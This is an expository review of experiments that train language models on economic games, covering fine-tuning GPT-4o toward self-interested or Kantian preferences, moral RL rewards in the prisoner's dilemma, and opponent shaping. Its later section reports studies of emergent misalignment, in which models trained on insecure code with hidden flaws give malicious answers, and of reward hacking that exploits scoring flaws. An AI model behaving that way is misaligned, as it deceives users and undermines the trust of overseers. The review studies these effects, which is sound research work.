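The 62 is the average of 34 and 90, because each player is equally likely to be the one who cooperates and gets exploited. None of the other six strategies scores higher than 65.3, so *homo moralis* plays 1|1|0. More generally, with these beliefs it cooperates first and returns cooperation only if 2R − S − T is at least 0.33 × (T − R).

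### From the function to the training examples

Lu and colleagues generated 400 games for each type, with whole-number payoffs between 0 and 100. They chose 320 because the target type's best strategy differed from that of an altruist or someone who dislikes inequality, and picked the other 80 at random. Each example contains an instruction describing the player's aims, a question giving the payoffs, and an answer that works through the calculation and ends with a strategy such as 1|0|0. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4o, which already had all of OpenAI's post-training, to reproduce the answers. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* instead builds moral aims into the rewards for reinforcement learning.

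The tests covered three games (the dilemma, a trust game and an ultimatum game), with six payoff settings per game and 50 sessions per setting. In the trust game, a trustee either shares the proceeds with an investor or keeps most of them. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers an equal or unequal split of 100 points, and the responder can reject an unequal offer, which leaves both with 10. The training examples included neither the trust game nor the ultimatum game, so both test transfer to new games.

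The tests also differed from training in form. Answers had to give choices and guesses about other players in a fixed format, and untuned GPT-4o was limited to 20 characters. The paper describes the conditions as identical, which suggests that the same limit applied to the tuned copies. If so, they had no room to write out the calculation they had learned.

### Play before and after

The table gives each choice as a percentage, averaged over the payoff settings. The "rational agent" is the copy trained on *homo economicus*, and the "moral agent" is the one trained on *homo moralis*. The target column is for *homo economicus* and uses the training beliefs for the first mover in the dilemma. Two targets are missing because they depend on beliefs that the training did not specify.

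| Choice | People | GPT-4o | Self-interested target | Rational agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma: cooperate first | 30 | 97 | 17 | 100 | 98 |
| Dilemma: return cooperation | 31 | 98 | 0 | 0 | 89 |
| Dilemma: cooperate after defection | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Trust: invest | 44 | 97 | – | 100 | 99 |
| Trust: share the proceeds | 33 | 95 | 0 | 55 | 88 |
| Ultimatum: offer an equal split | 51 | 96 | – | 100 | 100 |
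| Ultimatum: accept an unequal split | 91 | 92 | 100 | 56 | 49 |

Fine-tuning succeeded most clearly in changing how the rational agent replies to cooperation. The agent almost always cooperated in return before fine-tuning and never did afterward. As first mover, however, it cooperated in every session, although defecting was the better choice under its utility function in five of the six settings. Given the beliefs it reported during the tests, defecting would have been better in all six.

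Lu and colleagues suggest this happened because the training set contained many games in which cooperating first was the best choice. The structure of the task makes this explanation likely. T is always larger than R and P is always larger than S, so every correct answer for *homo economicus* ends in 0|0 and only the first digit depends on the payoffs. A model that always answered 1|0|0 would get many training examples right, and the rational agent gave that answer in every test of the dilemma.

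Its play in the other games doesn't look like self-interest either. As trustee, it shared the proceeds 77% of the time when keeping them paid 90 points but 33% of the time when keeping them paid 80, so it shared more often when that meant giving up more. In the ultimatum game, it rejected every offer of 15 points, although rejecting left it with only 10. Untuned GPT-4o had accepted that offer 54% of the time. The reasoning model o3-mini, with no special tuning, came much closer to *homo economicus*. It almost never cooperated in the dilemma or shared in the trust game, and it accepted every unequal offer.

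The moral agent is harder to judge because untuned GPT-4o already behaved much like its target. In four of the six dilemmas, *homo moralis* plays 1|1|0, which GPT-4o nearly always did before training, so only the other two can show much learning. With payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, mutual cooperation earns each player less than the average of 90 and 10, so *homo moralis* does not return cooperation. The moral agent returned it 32% of the time, down from 90% before training. With payoffs of 90, 55, 20 and 10, defecting again has slightly higher utility, but the agent returned cooperation every time. It also rejected about half of the unequal ultimatum offers, although *homo moralis* would accept them all.

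### Estimating preferences from choices

Lu and colleagues also fitted a broader utility function to each model's choices. It subtracts a penalty for being behind the other player (envy, α) and one for being ahead (guilt, β). They assumed that a model chooses strategy x with probability proportional to exp(u(x)/λ), where a larger λ means noisier choices, and chose the parameter values that made the observed choices most likely.

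| Parameter | People | GPT-4o | Rational agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy (α) | 0.16 | 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Guilt (β) | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Kantian weight (κ) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Noise (λ) | 7.19 | 1.77 | 4.53 | 2.41 |

The targets were zero for envy and guilt in both agents, and a Kantian weight (κ) of 0 for the rational agent and 0.5 for the moral one. The moral agent's κ came fairly close to its target, but the agent kept most of GPT-4o's guilt. Fine-tuning removed much of the guilt from the rational agent but moved its κ away from zero. Lu and colleagues point out that κ is very hard to estimate from the data when a player expects others to act as it does, because the two sums in the utility function are then almost equal.

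Estimates of this kind can be very unstable. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Kantian Preferences*, a set of slides by Chen, Lu and Hansen for an earlier version of the project, puts the rational agent's guilt parameter at about −43,000, with a standard error of about 305,000. When a model makes nearly the same choice every time, very different parameter values can fit its choices about equally well. The raw choices are therefore better evidence than the fitted preferences of what fine-tuning did.

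### Prices, cars and harmful requests

In a test further from the training game, two copies of a model set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each unit cost 1 to make, and a firm's sales were

q₁ = 100 · e^(8 − 4p₁) / (e^(8 − 4p₁) + e^(8 − 4p₂) + 1).

If each firm maximises its own profit in a single round, both charge 1.47 and earn about 22. If they act as one monopolist, both charge 1.93 and earn about 34. One prompt told the model to avoid anything that undermined profitability. The other encouraged risky experiments and pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The table shows average prices over the last 20 rounds of three runs.

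| Pair | Profit-protecting prompt | Competitive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Two rational agents | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Two moral agents | 1.64 | 1.44 |

Both tuned agents charged less than GPT-4o under either prompt, so training on a few hundred dilemmas seems to have affected pricing. However, each condition was run only three times, and changing the prompt affected prices more than fine-tuning did. When a moral agent faced a rational one, both charged around 1.67 under the first prompt and 1.49 under the second.

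Lu and colleagues see the moral agents' low prices as consistent with Kantian preferences, but the utility function they trained on favours higher prices. It gives weight to the profit a firm would earn if its rival charged the same price, which is highest at the monopoly price, and it leaves out customers' interests. In a single round, two *homo moralis* firms with κ at 0.5 would settle on a price of about 1.71, compared with 1.47 for two self-interested firms. Repeated play can sustain other prices for both types, so 1.71 is not a firm prediction for this experiment. Even so, the function does not explain why the moral agents charged the least.

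The moral-choice test used questions about self-driving cars that psychologists had earlier asked people. A car can hit 20 pedestrians or swerve and kill its own passengers, who are the respondent and either a family member or a coworker. Respondents rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to buy each kind of car.

| Car and fellow passenger | People | GPT-4o | Rational agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
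| Saves the most lives, family | 27 | 66 | 20 | 66 |
| Saves the most lives, coworker | 37 | 71 | 88 | 67 |
| Protects passengers, family | 46 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| Protects passengers, coworker | 41 | 21 | 1 | 2 |

The paper describes the rational agent's lower rating when family is at risk as self-interested, but a buyer who cared only about itself would want the car that protects its passengers, whoever else was in it, and the rational agent rated that car close to zero. The average of 20 is also misleading. The standard deviation of 40.1 is what 200 answers would give if 80% were 0 and 20% were 100, so the agent apparently would buy neither car most of the time. The moral agent's ratings for the life-saving car were nearly the same as untuned GPT-4o's, so it is hard to attribute them to fine-tuning.

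A larger change appeared in an area where neither utility function makes any prediction. On StrongREJECT, a test of tricks for getting models to produce harmful content, the safety score rose from 0.22 for GPT-4o to 0.84 for a fine-tuned version, which *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* (Chen, Hansen and Lu) identifies as the moral agent. None of this version's training examples concerned harmful requests. It still complied with 96% of harmless requests that contained alarming words, so it wasn't refusing everything.

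### A change in wording as large as a change in training

In their main tests, Lu and colleagues used instructions they had rewritten for language models. In an appendix, they gave untuned GPT-4o the original instructions for human participants. After the other player had defected, the model cooperated 95% of the time with the original instructions and 2% of the time with the rewritten ones. The other choices in the dilemma hardly changed, with cooperating first going from 95% to 97% and returning cooperation from 95% to 98%.

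The two sets of results describe very different players, although the paper calls them qualitatively similar. One player cooperates whatever happens, while the other refuses to be exploited. The difference may come from the rewritten instructions, which are much shorter and tell the model to choose what it thinks will maximise its points. A habit of picking the first option could also have increased cooperation under the original wording, where cooperation was listed first and coded 1 at all three decision points.

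Lu and colleagues used the same prompt before and after fine-tuning. Rewriting the instructions cut untuned GPT-4o's rate of cooperation after a defection from 95% to 2%, and fine-tuning it into the rational agent lowered the rate to 0%. If they had compared GPT-4o under the original instructions with the rational agent under the rewritten ones, they would have attributed the whole drop to fine-tuning, when almost all of it came from the wording. The appendix compares the two sets of instructions only for untuned GPT-4o, so it does not show how large the effect of fine-tuning would be under the original ones.

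Untuned GPT-4o was also tested with prompts to see whether they alone could produce the trained behaviour. When told to be purely self-interested, it still cooperated almost every time after the other player cooperated, while the rational agent never did. This is the best evidence that fine-tuning achieved something a simple instruction could not. The same instruction also raised cooperation after a defection from 2% to 34%, which is hard to explain as self-interest. In the ultimatum game, however, fine-tuning was not needed to lower acceptance of unequal offers, because a prompt asking for moral reasoning reduced it from 92% to 52%, close to the moral agent's 49%.

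The tuned agents were also sensitive to instructions, although Lu and colleagues conclude that identity cues, which tell the model what kind of decision-maker it is, had little effect. Without these cues, the rational agent shared the proceeds in the trust game 9% of the time instead of 55%, which was much closer to its target. The moral agent also improved in some cases. In the dilemma with payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10, it answered 0|0|1 every time without the cues. That is the best strategy under its utility function and the training beliefs, although by a tiny margin.

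### How far the target predicted the result

Someone who knew the target utility function could have predicted that the rational agent would stop returning cooperation, which tests of untuned GPT-4o gave no reason to expect, but not how it would treat an investor or respond to a low offer. The training examples predicted the agent's first moves better than the function did, because they showed how often the right answer began with a 1. Anyone forecasting the effects of fine-tuning would therefore want to see both the stated goal and the examples, and to check whether a simpler rule would produce most of the same answers.

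Chen, Hansen and Lu argue that a profile of a model's preferences is useful for regulation only if it predicts behaviour beyond the games used to estimate it. They would also require new tests whenever the model, its prompt or its tools change. The rational agent's fitted profile mispredicts its behaviour even within the original games. Its parameters imply that the agent would accept a 15-point offer more than half the time, but it rejected that offer in all 50 sessions.

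## Reinforcement learning on the prisoner's dilemma and its spread to other games

Lu, Chen and Hansen gave GPT-4o worked answers to imitate, while two other teams used reinforcement learning on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with opposite aims. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi rewarded moral play and found that some of it carried over to other games. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, a 2025 workshop paper, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for the points it won from a cooperative opponent. The model then made more selfish choices in tasks outside its training.

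Both results show that training on one small game can change a model's behaviour elsewhere, but what carries over is much less clear. The model may have learned a value, such as caring about the other player's points, picked up only a habit of giving certain answers, or begun to portray a different kind of character.

### Four rewards for one game

Tennant and colleagues trained Gemma2-2b-it, a Google model with 2 billion parameters that had already been trained to follow instructions. They chose a small model because many agents that run on people's own devices will probably be small too. The payoffs were T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The prompt showed the payoff table and both players' last moves, but did not name the game or mention cooperation. They labelled the moves "action1" and "action2" so that the model could not just repeat text about the prisoner's dilemma from its training data.

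In the main runs, the model played against either tit-for-tat or another language model learning at the same time. Further runs used opponents that moved at random, always cooperated or always defected. After each batch of games, the researchers updated the model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update changes the model. They penalised any answer other than the two permitted actions.

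They compared four rewards. In the table, π_M and π_O are the points the model and its opponent earn in the current round, and ξ is a fixed penalty. The last two columns show which move earns more reward in that round and by how much.

| Reward | Formula | If the opponent last cooperated | If the opponent last defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | π_M | Defect, by 1 | Defect, by 1 |
| Norm | −ξ for defecting after the opponent cooperated, otherwise 0 | Cooperate, by ξ | No difference |
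| Total points | π_M + π_O | Cooperate, by 2 | Cooperate, by 2 |
| Own points and norm | π_M, minus ξ for defecting after the opponent cooperated | Cooperate, by ξ − 1 | Defect, by 1 |

The paper calls the norm reward deontological, after the view that an act is right if it follows certain rules. It calls the total-points reward utilitarian, after the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall.

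The norm reward does not favour tit-for-tat over always cooperating, because both avoid every penalty. If a model trained this way also cooperates with defectors, the behaviour must come from the starting model or from overgeneralising what the model learned about cooperators. When the reward also includes the model's own points and ξ is larger than 1, the best move in each round is to copy the opponent's last move.

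Against tit-for-tat, a model that defects loses points in the next round. By the formula for the repeated game, cooperation does at least as well as defection once the weight on the next round reaches (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or one third. Rewarding a model only for its own points could therefore teach it to cooperate, if training credits each move with the points it leads to later. If training credits a move only with the points from its own round, the reward will teach defection.

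The opponent determines which situations the model practises. The model almost never has a chance to break the norm against an opponent that always defects, since only the random opening position can contain a cooperative move. Once the model has learned to cooperate, it rarely faces a defection from tit-for-tat. Researchers have to test the trained model against scripted defectors to find out how it treats them.

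The prompt's wording also makes the results harder to interpret. Models were asked which action would achieve "the highest possible score in points", although three of the four rewards were for something else. In any single round, a model trained on the two players' total points was rewarded for ignoring that request. It may have learned to give weight to the opponent's points, or only to disregard the phrase.

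### What the small model learned

In the training game, the models learned strategies that fitted their moral rewards. Tennant and colleagues also rewarded models for their own points in the first half of the episodes, then for following the norm or for total points in the second half. The moral reward could undo the selfish strategy the models had learned first.

The paper calls this unlearning, meaning that the model gives some principles priority over others, not that it loses the earlier strategy. The strategy could still be easy to bring back. One test would be to reward the retrained model for its own points again and compare how quickly it returns to defection with how quickly a model that was never selfish learns to defect.

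Some of the moral strategies also carried over to several other matrix games, which, like the prisoner's dilemma, consist of a table of payoffs for each combination of moves. Choosing between two moves in a payoff table is close in form to the training task, so this transfer is weak evidence of how the model would haggle over a price.

The behavior to expect from a model in a new game also depends on exactly what it learned. A goal based on total points carries over easily, because the model only has to add up the payoffs. A norm against betrayal applies only in games where one of the moves counts as a betrayal, and some games have no such move.

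One of the dilemmas in Lu and colleagues' tests shows how much the possible lessons can differ. Its payoffs are T = 90, R = 45, P = 15 and S = 10, so two cooperators earn 90 points together, while a defector and a cooperator earn 100. Suppose the model moves second, after seeing the other player's choice.

| What the model learned | Reply to cooperation | Reply to defection |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise its own points | Defect | Defect |
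| Never betray a cooperator | Cooperate | Either |
| Maximise total points | Defect | Cooperate |
| Pick the label that meant "cooperate" in training | Cooperate | Cooperate |

In the training game, a model that maximises total points plays the same way as one that always picks the same label. In this game, the two respond differently when the other player cooperates. The model that maximises the total defects against cooperators and cooperates with defectors, which looks strange but follows from its reward under these payoffs. A researcher who scored only the cooperation rate would rate this model lower even though it maximises the total correctly.

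### Checking for a habit with labels

Tennant and colleagues repeated their baseline training with "action1" and "action2" swapped to see whether the choice of symbols affected the results. The model behaved slightly differently early on, but the overall course of learning was the same. So the results don't depend on an initial preference for one symbol. A preference like this made several base models look cooperative in *Coopshift*.

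A model can still learn to prefer a symbol during training. The same symbol stood for cooperation throughout each run, so a model trained on the total-points reward could earn the maximum by always answering "action1", without using the payoffs. Swapping the symbols before training would produce a model that always answers "action2" and earns just as much. To detect such a habit, researchers have to change the labels after training, by swapping them or using new ones. A model is less likely to learn this habit from the reward that combines its own points with the norm, because the best answer then depends on the opponent's last move.

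Training can also be set up so that the habit brings no advantage. *GIFT* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on nine matrix games in which the program randomly multiplies all the payoffs by −1 or leaves them alone, shifts them up or down by 100, and varies the wording of the prompt. Adding a constant preserves each game's equilibrium, but reversing the signs doesn't if players still want the higher number, although the paper claims that all these changes preserve it. With the signs reversed on the payoffs that Tennant and colleagues used, cooperation would earn −3 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector, while defection would earn −4 and −1, so cooperation would become the better move in both cases. This helps prevent label habits, because no fixed answer is right in both versions.

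### A model rewarded for exploiting a cooperator

Jiao and colleagues trained a model to maximise its own payoff in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to defect. They then gave both the original model and the trained one the dictator game, a test of social value orientation and the Narcissistic Admiration and Rivalry Questionnaire. The social value orientation test is a series of choices about dividing resources between oneself and someone else, and the questionnaire asks people how far they agree with statements about their own greatness and about their rivals. The trained model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than the original.

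The abstract doesn't name the model or give a sample size or effect size, so the result shows the direction in which behaviour changed, but not by how much or in which models the change would appear. Several explanations also remain possible, because the trained model is compared only with the untrained one.

Against an opponent that always cooperates, defection earns the most points because it never provokes retaliation. The same holds in Fontana and colleagues' games against opponents that ignored the model's moves. The model may have learned to treat each task as a problem of maximising its own payoff. This would be enough to make it look selfish in the dictator game and in social value orientation, since both also involve choosing amounts for itself and another party.

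The questionnaire is more informative because it contains no payoffs. But if agreement always counts towards narcissism, a model that has become more inclined to agree, or to pick larger numbers, will appear more narcissistic even if only its use of the answer scale has changed. Including statements worded in the opposite direction would reveal this, as would a questionnaire on an unrelated subject.

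A better control would keep the reward and change the opponent. A model that takes later rounds into account earns the most against tit-for-tat by cooperating. Researchers could train one copy on its own points against tit-for-tat and another against a player who always cooperates. Both would learn to maximise their own points, but only the second would do so by exploiting its opponent. If both became stingier in the dictator game, the reward would be the likely cause, whereas a change in only the second would suggest that learning to exploit mattered.

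### From questionnaires and single choices to a disposition

Psychologists use these short tests because their scores correlate with how people behave. For example, *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) notes that people's social value orientation correlates with cooperation in the centipede game, where two players take turns and can either continue or stop and take the larger share. This correlation may not hold for language models. To show that it does, researchers would have to test many models on both the questionnaire and repeated games, and find that the ones with more prosocial scores also cooperate more.

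There is reason to doubt that it would hold closely. In *Coopshift*, preference and reward tuning raised contributions to a public good in single decisions but not in repeated play. The Claude model that defected in almost every one-shot dilemma run by Tewolde and colleagues cooperated in the first round of all of Affonso's repeated games, although the prompts also differed. *LLM culture shock*, a small pilot study posted on a forum, adds weak evidence for the same doubt, as it found that models' descriptions of themselves diverged from their behaviour.

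Individual choices are also easy to change without any training. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2025), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, found that most models favour equal splits in games like the dictator game, but keep more for themselves when the social context is hidden. Telling the model to adopt a persona had a more limited effect. So a model's generosity in these games depends a good deal on whether the task is presented as an interaction between people, and training on payoff tables may make a model less likely to treat it as one.

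The tests are still useful. If a change appeared under several framings, including some with no numbers and some that describe a real relationship, it would be hard to explain as a misreading of the task. Testing with the same single wording before and after training can't rule out a misreading, given how much GPT-4o's play changed when Lu and colleagues rewrote the instructions.

### Insecure code and broad misalignment

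A much larger body of work outside games shows that narrow training can affect behaviour that seems unrelated to it. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, to train GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. On selected questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it gave harmful or malicious answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for fine-tuned GPT-4.1. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

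Control models trained on secure code did not develop the problem, so training on code wasn't enough to cause it. Models trained on the same insecure answers didn't develop it either when the requests openly asked for flawed code, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues infer that the assistant's perceived intent matters, and that a model learning to slip flaws into a stranger's program is also learning to act like someone who would do that.

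Jiao and colleagues' result could have the same cause, since exploiting a partner who keeps cooperating may also imply something about the player's character. But defection is a far more ambiguous sign of character than sabotage, because most games permit it and the model is often prompted to do it.

How far a trained behaviour spreads depends on the format of the training data as well as its intent. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on number sequences that a model had produced under an instruction to be evil, with the instruction removed. The trained model gave misaligned answers more often when the test question more closely matched the format of the training examples. Asking the insecure-code models to reply in a Python template also raised their misalignment rates, even in models that had seemed unaffected. A safety test in ordinary conversation could therefore miss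 a change that appears when the model works in the format it was trained on. If a model was trained on payoff tables, testing it only with payoff tables will probably overstate how far the change has spread.

The effect does not require post-training. When Betley and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on insecure code, it answered every question with code, so they had to place the questions inside a web application. There, it gave misaligned answers more often than the post-trained version did. They are cautious about the size of the difference, because an answer can be both insecure code and a malicious statement.

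Other training data can have the same effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the change as broad but uneven across questions. In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit flaws in its scoring without making it broadly malicious. The model sometimes found new exploits in unfamiliar settings, but its bad behaviour hardly spread beyond chasing easy rewards.

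### Rewarding good conduct

The spread can also be beneficial. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, trained an OpenAI model on invented but realistic conversations that test fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the other 95% was standard reinforcement learning data. They trained a comparison model on only the standard data, using the same amount of computing.

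The trained model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that the team had not used in training, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The gain was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and the model did significantly worse on three. On the 16 evaluations that used data from real users, the average gain was 3.6 points.

Two further runs help show how the change spreads. In one, the trait conversations came only from health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, and its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its gain of 3.7 points on one test of general misalignment could be due to chance. In the other run, the team used the full set of trait conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten evaluations, while the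 trait reward had improved seven of them. So the reward caused the spread, not exposure to the conversations alone. Both prisoner's dilemma experiments should be read with this kind of control in mind, because playing thousands of rounds might change a model whatever the reward is.

Jagadeesh and colleagues found that part of the improvement came with more refusals, which rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. When they compared only questions that both models had answered, the trained model was still better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

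The paper's evaluations mostly concern honesty, cheating, safety and health. They don't show that a model trained on these traits would cooperate more in a social dilemma. A more truthful model buying for a user might reveal the user's reservation price, which would help the seller and hurt the user. A fairer model might lean towards an equal split of the surplus whether or not its user wanted one.

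### Value, habit or character

A learned value, a label habit and a change in the character that a model portrays can all produce the same choices in the training game. They lead to different predictions elsewhere:

| Test after training | Value | Label habit | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename or swap the actions | Picks the same outcome as before | Follows the old label, or has no clear preference | Picks an outcome that suits the character |
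| Change the payoffs so that another action serves the value | Switches action | Keeps the same answer | Switches only if the character would |
| Ask for advice or an opinion, with no payoffs | Changes only where the value bears on the question | Little change | Changes in tone and content on many subjects |
| Assign a different role in the prompt | Persists if it doesn't depend on the role | Persists if the format is the same | Likely to weaken |

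In practice, the predictions are harder to tell apart, because a model can learn several of these things at once. A character can also include a value, and then the two would differ only in the range of subjects they affect.

For emergent misalignment, the evidence favours a change in character. The training examples taught a programming fault, but the model's opinions about humans and its advice on marriage also changed. Earlier research that Betley and colleagues discuss found an internal feature linked to a "toxic persona". This feature became stronger after such training and then activated on unrelated requests. Zhang and colleagues also found moderate to high overlap between the changes in a model's internal activity on training prompts and those on unrelated test questions.

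A single trait can't account for everything, though. The activation-steering study pushed its misaligned Llama model's internal activity towards honesty while the model answered. This raised its score on an honesty test from 46.2% to between 74.6% and 79.4%, well above the 56.3% it scored before the harmful training. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 40.7% but was still between 20.8% and 24.2%.

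OpenAI's evaluations also suggest that models seem to share some general tendency towards good behaviour, but that most of what makes a model do well on one alignment test doesn't help it on another. Across the company's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average correlation between pairs of alignment evaluations was only 0.107. The single factor that explained the most variation accounted for 28.2% of it, compared with 15% to 21% in shuffled data.

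It is unclear what the models learned in the two prisoner's dilemma experiments. The transfer Tennant and colleagues found could reflect a learned value, or a rule about payoff tables that happens to give the same answers. Jiao and colleagues' questionnaire results hint at a change in character, but the results of their other two tasks would look the same if the model had only learned to pick the largest number among its own payoffs.

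The control with openly requested code could be adapted to settle part of this. One copy of a model would learn to defect against a partner described as a person who trusts it, and another would learn the same defections against a partner described as a test program that has no use for its points. The payoffs, labels and correct moves would be identical, so a habit of choosing a certain label or a rule about numbers should spread equally from both. If only the copy trained against the trusting person became more selfish in the dictator game, the description of the partner would have to be the cause.

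## Several learning agents trained together in social dilemmas

Jiao and colleagues trained one model against a cooperative opponent. When both players are learning, each must adapt to the other's changing behavior. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models together on three social dilemmas. Ordinary reinforcement learning led Qwen, Llama and Gemma models to play greedily. Adding one term to the training update, while keeping the same games and reward, usually produced players that reciprocated cooperation and punished greed.

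### Three games with one conflict

The simplest game is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. As in Tennant and colleagues' experiments, the prompt doesn't name the game and uses neutral labels for the moves, here A for cooperating and B for defecting.

In the second game, called Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. A hat may be worth 10 points to one player and 1 to the other, and likewise for the books and balls. Both players see all the values, which change every round, and simultaneously state how many of each item they want. If their claims to the hats add up to ten or less, both get what they claimed. Otherwise, they share the hats in proportion to their claims, so two claims of ten give each player five.

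Claiming all ten hats always gets a player the most hats it can in that round, but the pair earns more if each item goes to whoever values it more. Two players who divide the items this way average 127.5 points each per round, compared with 82.5 for two who claim everything.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds private information and conversation. Two players divide ten coins. Each secretly receives rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Neither can tell who has the winning hand without hearing from the other. Each player sends one message, and then both claim coins. The hands and claims become public before the next round, so a player can punish a lie or a greedy claim.

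Suppose the messages are honest. A cooperative player claims all the coins with a winning hand and none with a losing one, while a greedy player always claims all ten. Since each player has the winning hand half the time, one player's average points per round are:

| | Cooperative partner | Greedy partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative** | 50 | 25 |
| **Greedy** | 52.5 | 27.5 |

These payoffs have the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma, but the temptation is very small. Being greedy gains a player 2.5 points and lowers its partner's score by 25. Self-interested players using grim trigger can sustain cooperation if they give the next round a weight of at least (52.5 − 50)/(52.5 − 27.5), or 0.1. The weight used in training was 0.96.

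Lying can raise a player's score a little more. A player with the losing hand gets ten coins instead of five if it convinces a cooperative partner that it has the winning hand. The liar gains 5 points, while the partner loses 50.

### Ordinary training and the drift to greed

Piche and colleagues' ordinary method adapts GRPO to games with several rounds and two learners. For each round, the training program adds up the points a player earned from then on, giving later rounds less weight. It then subtracts the average total for the same round in other games that had the same random draws. The difference is the player's advantage, A. Training makes what the player did in that round more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

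Each player's update uses only that player's own advantage and treats the partner as a fixed part of the game. It accounts for the partner's replies within the game, but not for how the update will affect what the partner learns. In these experiments, one set of parameters played both sides, so each model learned by playing against itself.

Agents trained together in the prisoner's dilemma tend to end up defecting. Defecting earns more in any single round, so training makes both agents defect more often unless each agent's later moves depend on what the other did. They could sustain cooperation if both reciprocated, because the training gave the next round a weight of 0.9, well above the 0.5 that cooperation requires. But an agent has no incentive to stop defecting against a partner that hasn't yet learned to punish it.

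The researchers trained already post-trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Every model ended up playing greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they all began with average payoffs above the greedy level and drifted down to it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models rose above the greedy level for a while and then fell back, while the Llama and Gemma models started low and went straight to greedy play.

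Piche and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can remove the cooperative habits that language models start with. The starting payoffs are weak evidence that the models had such habits, because random play would produce the same pattern as Llama and Gemma, starting above the greedy level in the prisoner's dilemma and below it in the two splitting games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players that pick A or B at random average 2.25 points each, while greedy players get 1. In the splitting games, two players that claim random amounts leave some items unclaimed and earn about 82% of what greedy players do. Training on the splitting games probably taught Llama and Gemma how to play. The Qwen models provide better evidence of lost cooperation, since they did better than greedy players before they became greedy themselves.

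In Trust-and-Split, the greedy models truthfully told each other which hand they held and then claimed all ten coins. Lying would have gained them nothing, because their partner would have claimed all ten whatever message it received.

### An update that counts the partner's gains

To avoid this outcome, Piche and colleagues adapted the method in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024). It is a form of opponent shaping, in which a learner takes into account how its behaviour will affect what others learn. Small networks trained with an earlier opponent-shaping method, LOLA, learned tit-for-tat, but the computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, so it can't be used for language models.

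Where ordinary training multiplies the adjustment for round t by the agent's own advantage, Advantage Alignment multiplies it by

A¹ₜ + βγ · A²ₜ · Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ.

A¹ₜ is the agent's advantage in the current round, the only part that ordinary training uses. A²ₜ is the partner's advantage in the same round, which is positive if the partner did better than usual from that round on. The sum of the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds measures how well the game has gone for the agent so far. The discount γ gives recent rounds more weight, and β sets the strength of the whole added term.

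Piche and colleagues used β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 for the prisoner's dilemma, so βγ is 0.45. Suppose, with advantages invented for this example, that cooperating in this round lowers the agent's score by 1 point relative to its average and raises the partner's by 3, and that defecting does the reverse. Suppose also that the running account is +2 if the partner has recently treated the agent well and −2 if it has treated the agent badly.

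| Partner's recent conduct | Agent's move | Ordinary update | Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (+2) | Cooperate | −1 | −1 + 0.45 × 3 × 2 = +1.7 |
| Good (+2) | Defect | +1 | 1 − 0.45 × 3 × 2 = −1.7 |
| Bad (−2) | Cooperate | −1 | −1 − 0.45 × 3 × 2 = −3.7 |
| Bad (−2) | Defect | +1 | 1 + 0.45 × 3 × 2 = +3.7 |

Ordinary training favours defection whether the partner has treated the agent well or badly. Advantage Alignment favours cooperation with a partner that has treated the agent well, and favours defection more strongly than ordinary training does against one that has treated it badly. Over many games, this pushes the agent towards reciprocity.

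The agent is still pursuing only its own points. Duque and colleagues derive the term by assuming that the partner is also learning, and that it chooses an action more often when it expects more points from it. If the partner cooperates in round three and then does well in round four, its training will credit the result to the earlier cooperation and make that cooperation more likely. The agent therefore gives up some points in round four so that its partner will learn to cooperate in round three.

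The running account records the agent's results, which do not always reflect how its partner behaved. An agent that has just earned 5 points by defecting against a cooperator also has a positive account, so the added term favours helping the partner it exploited.

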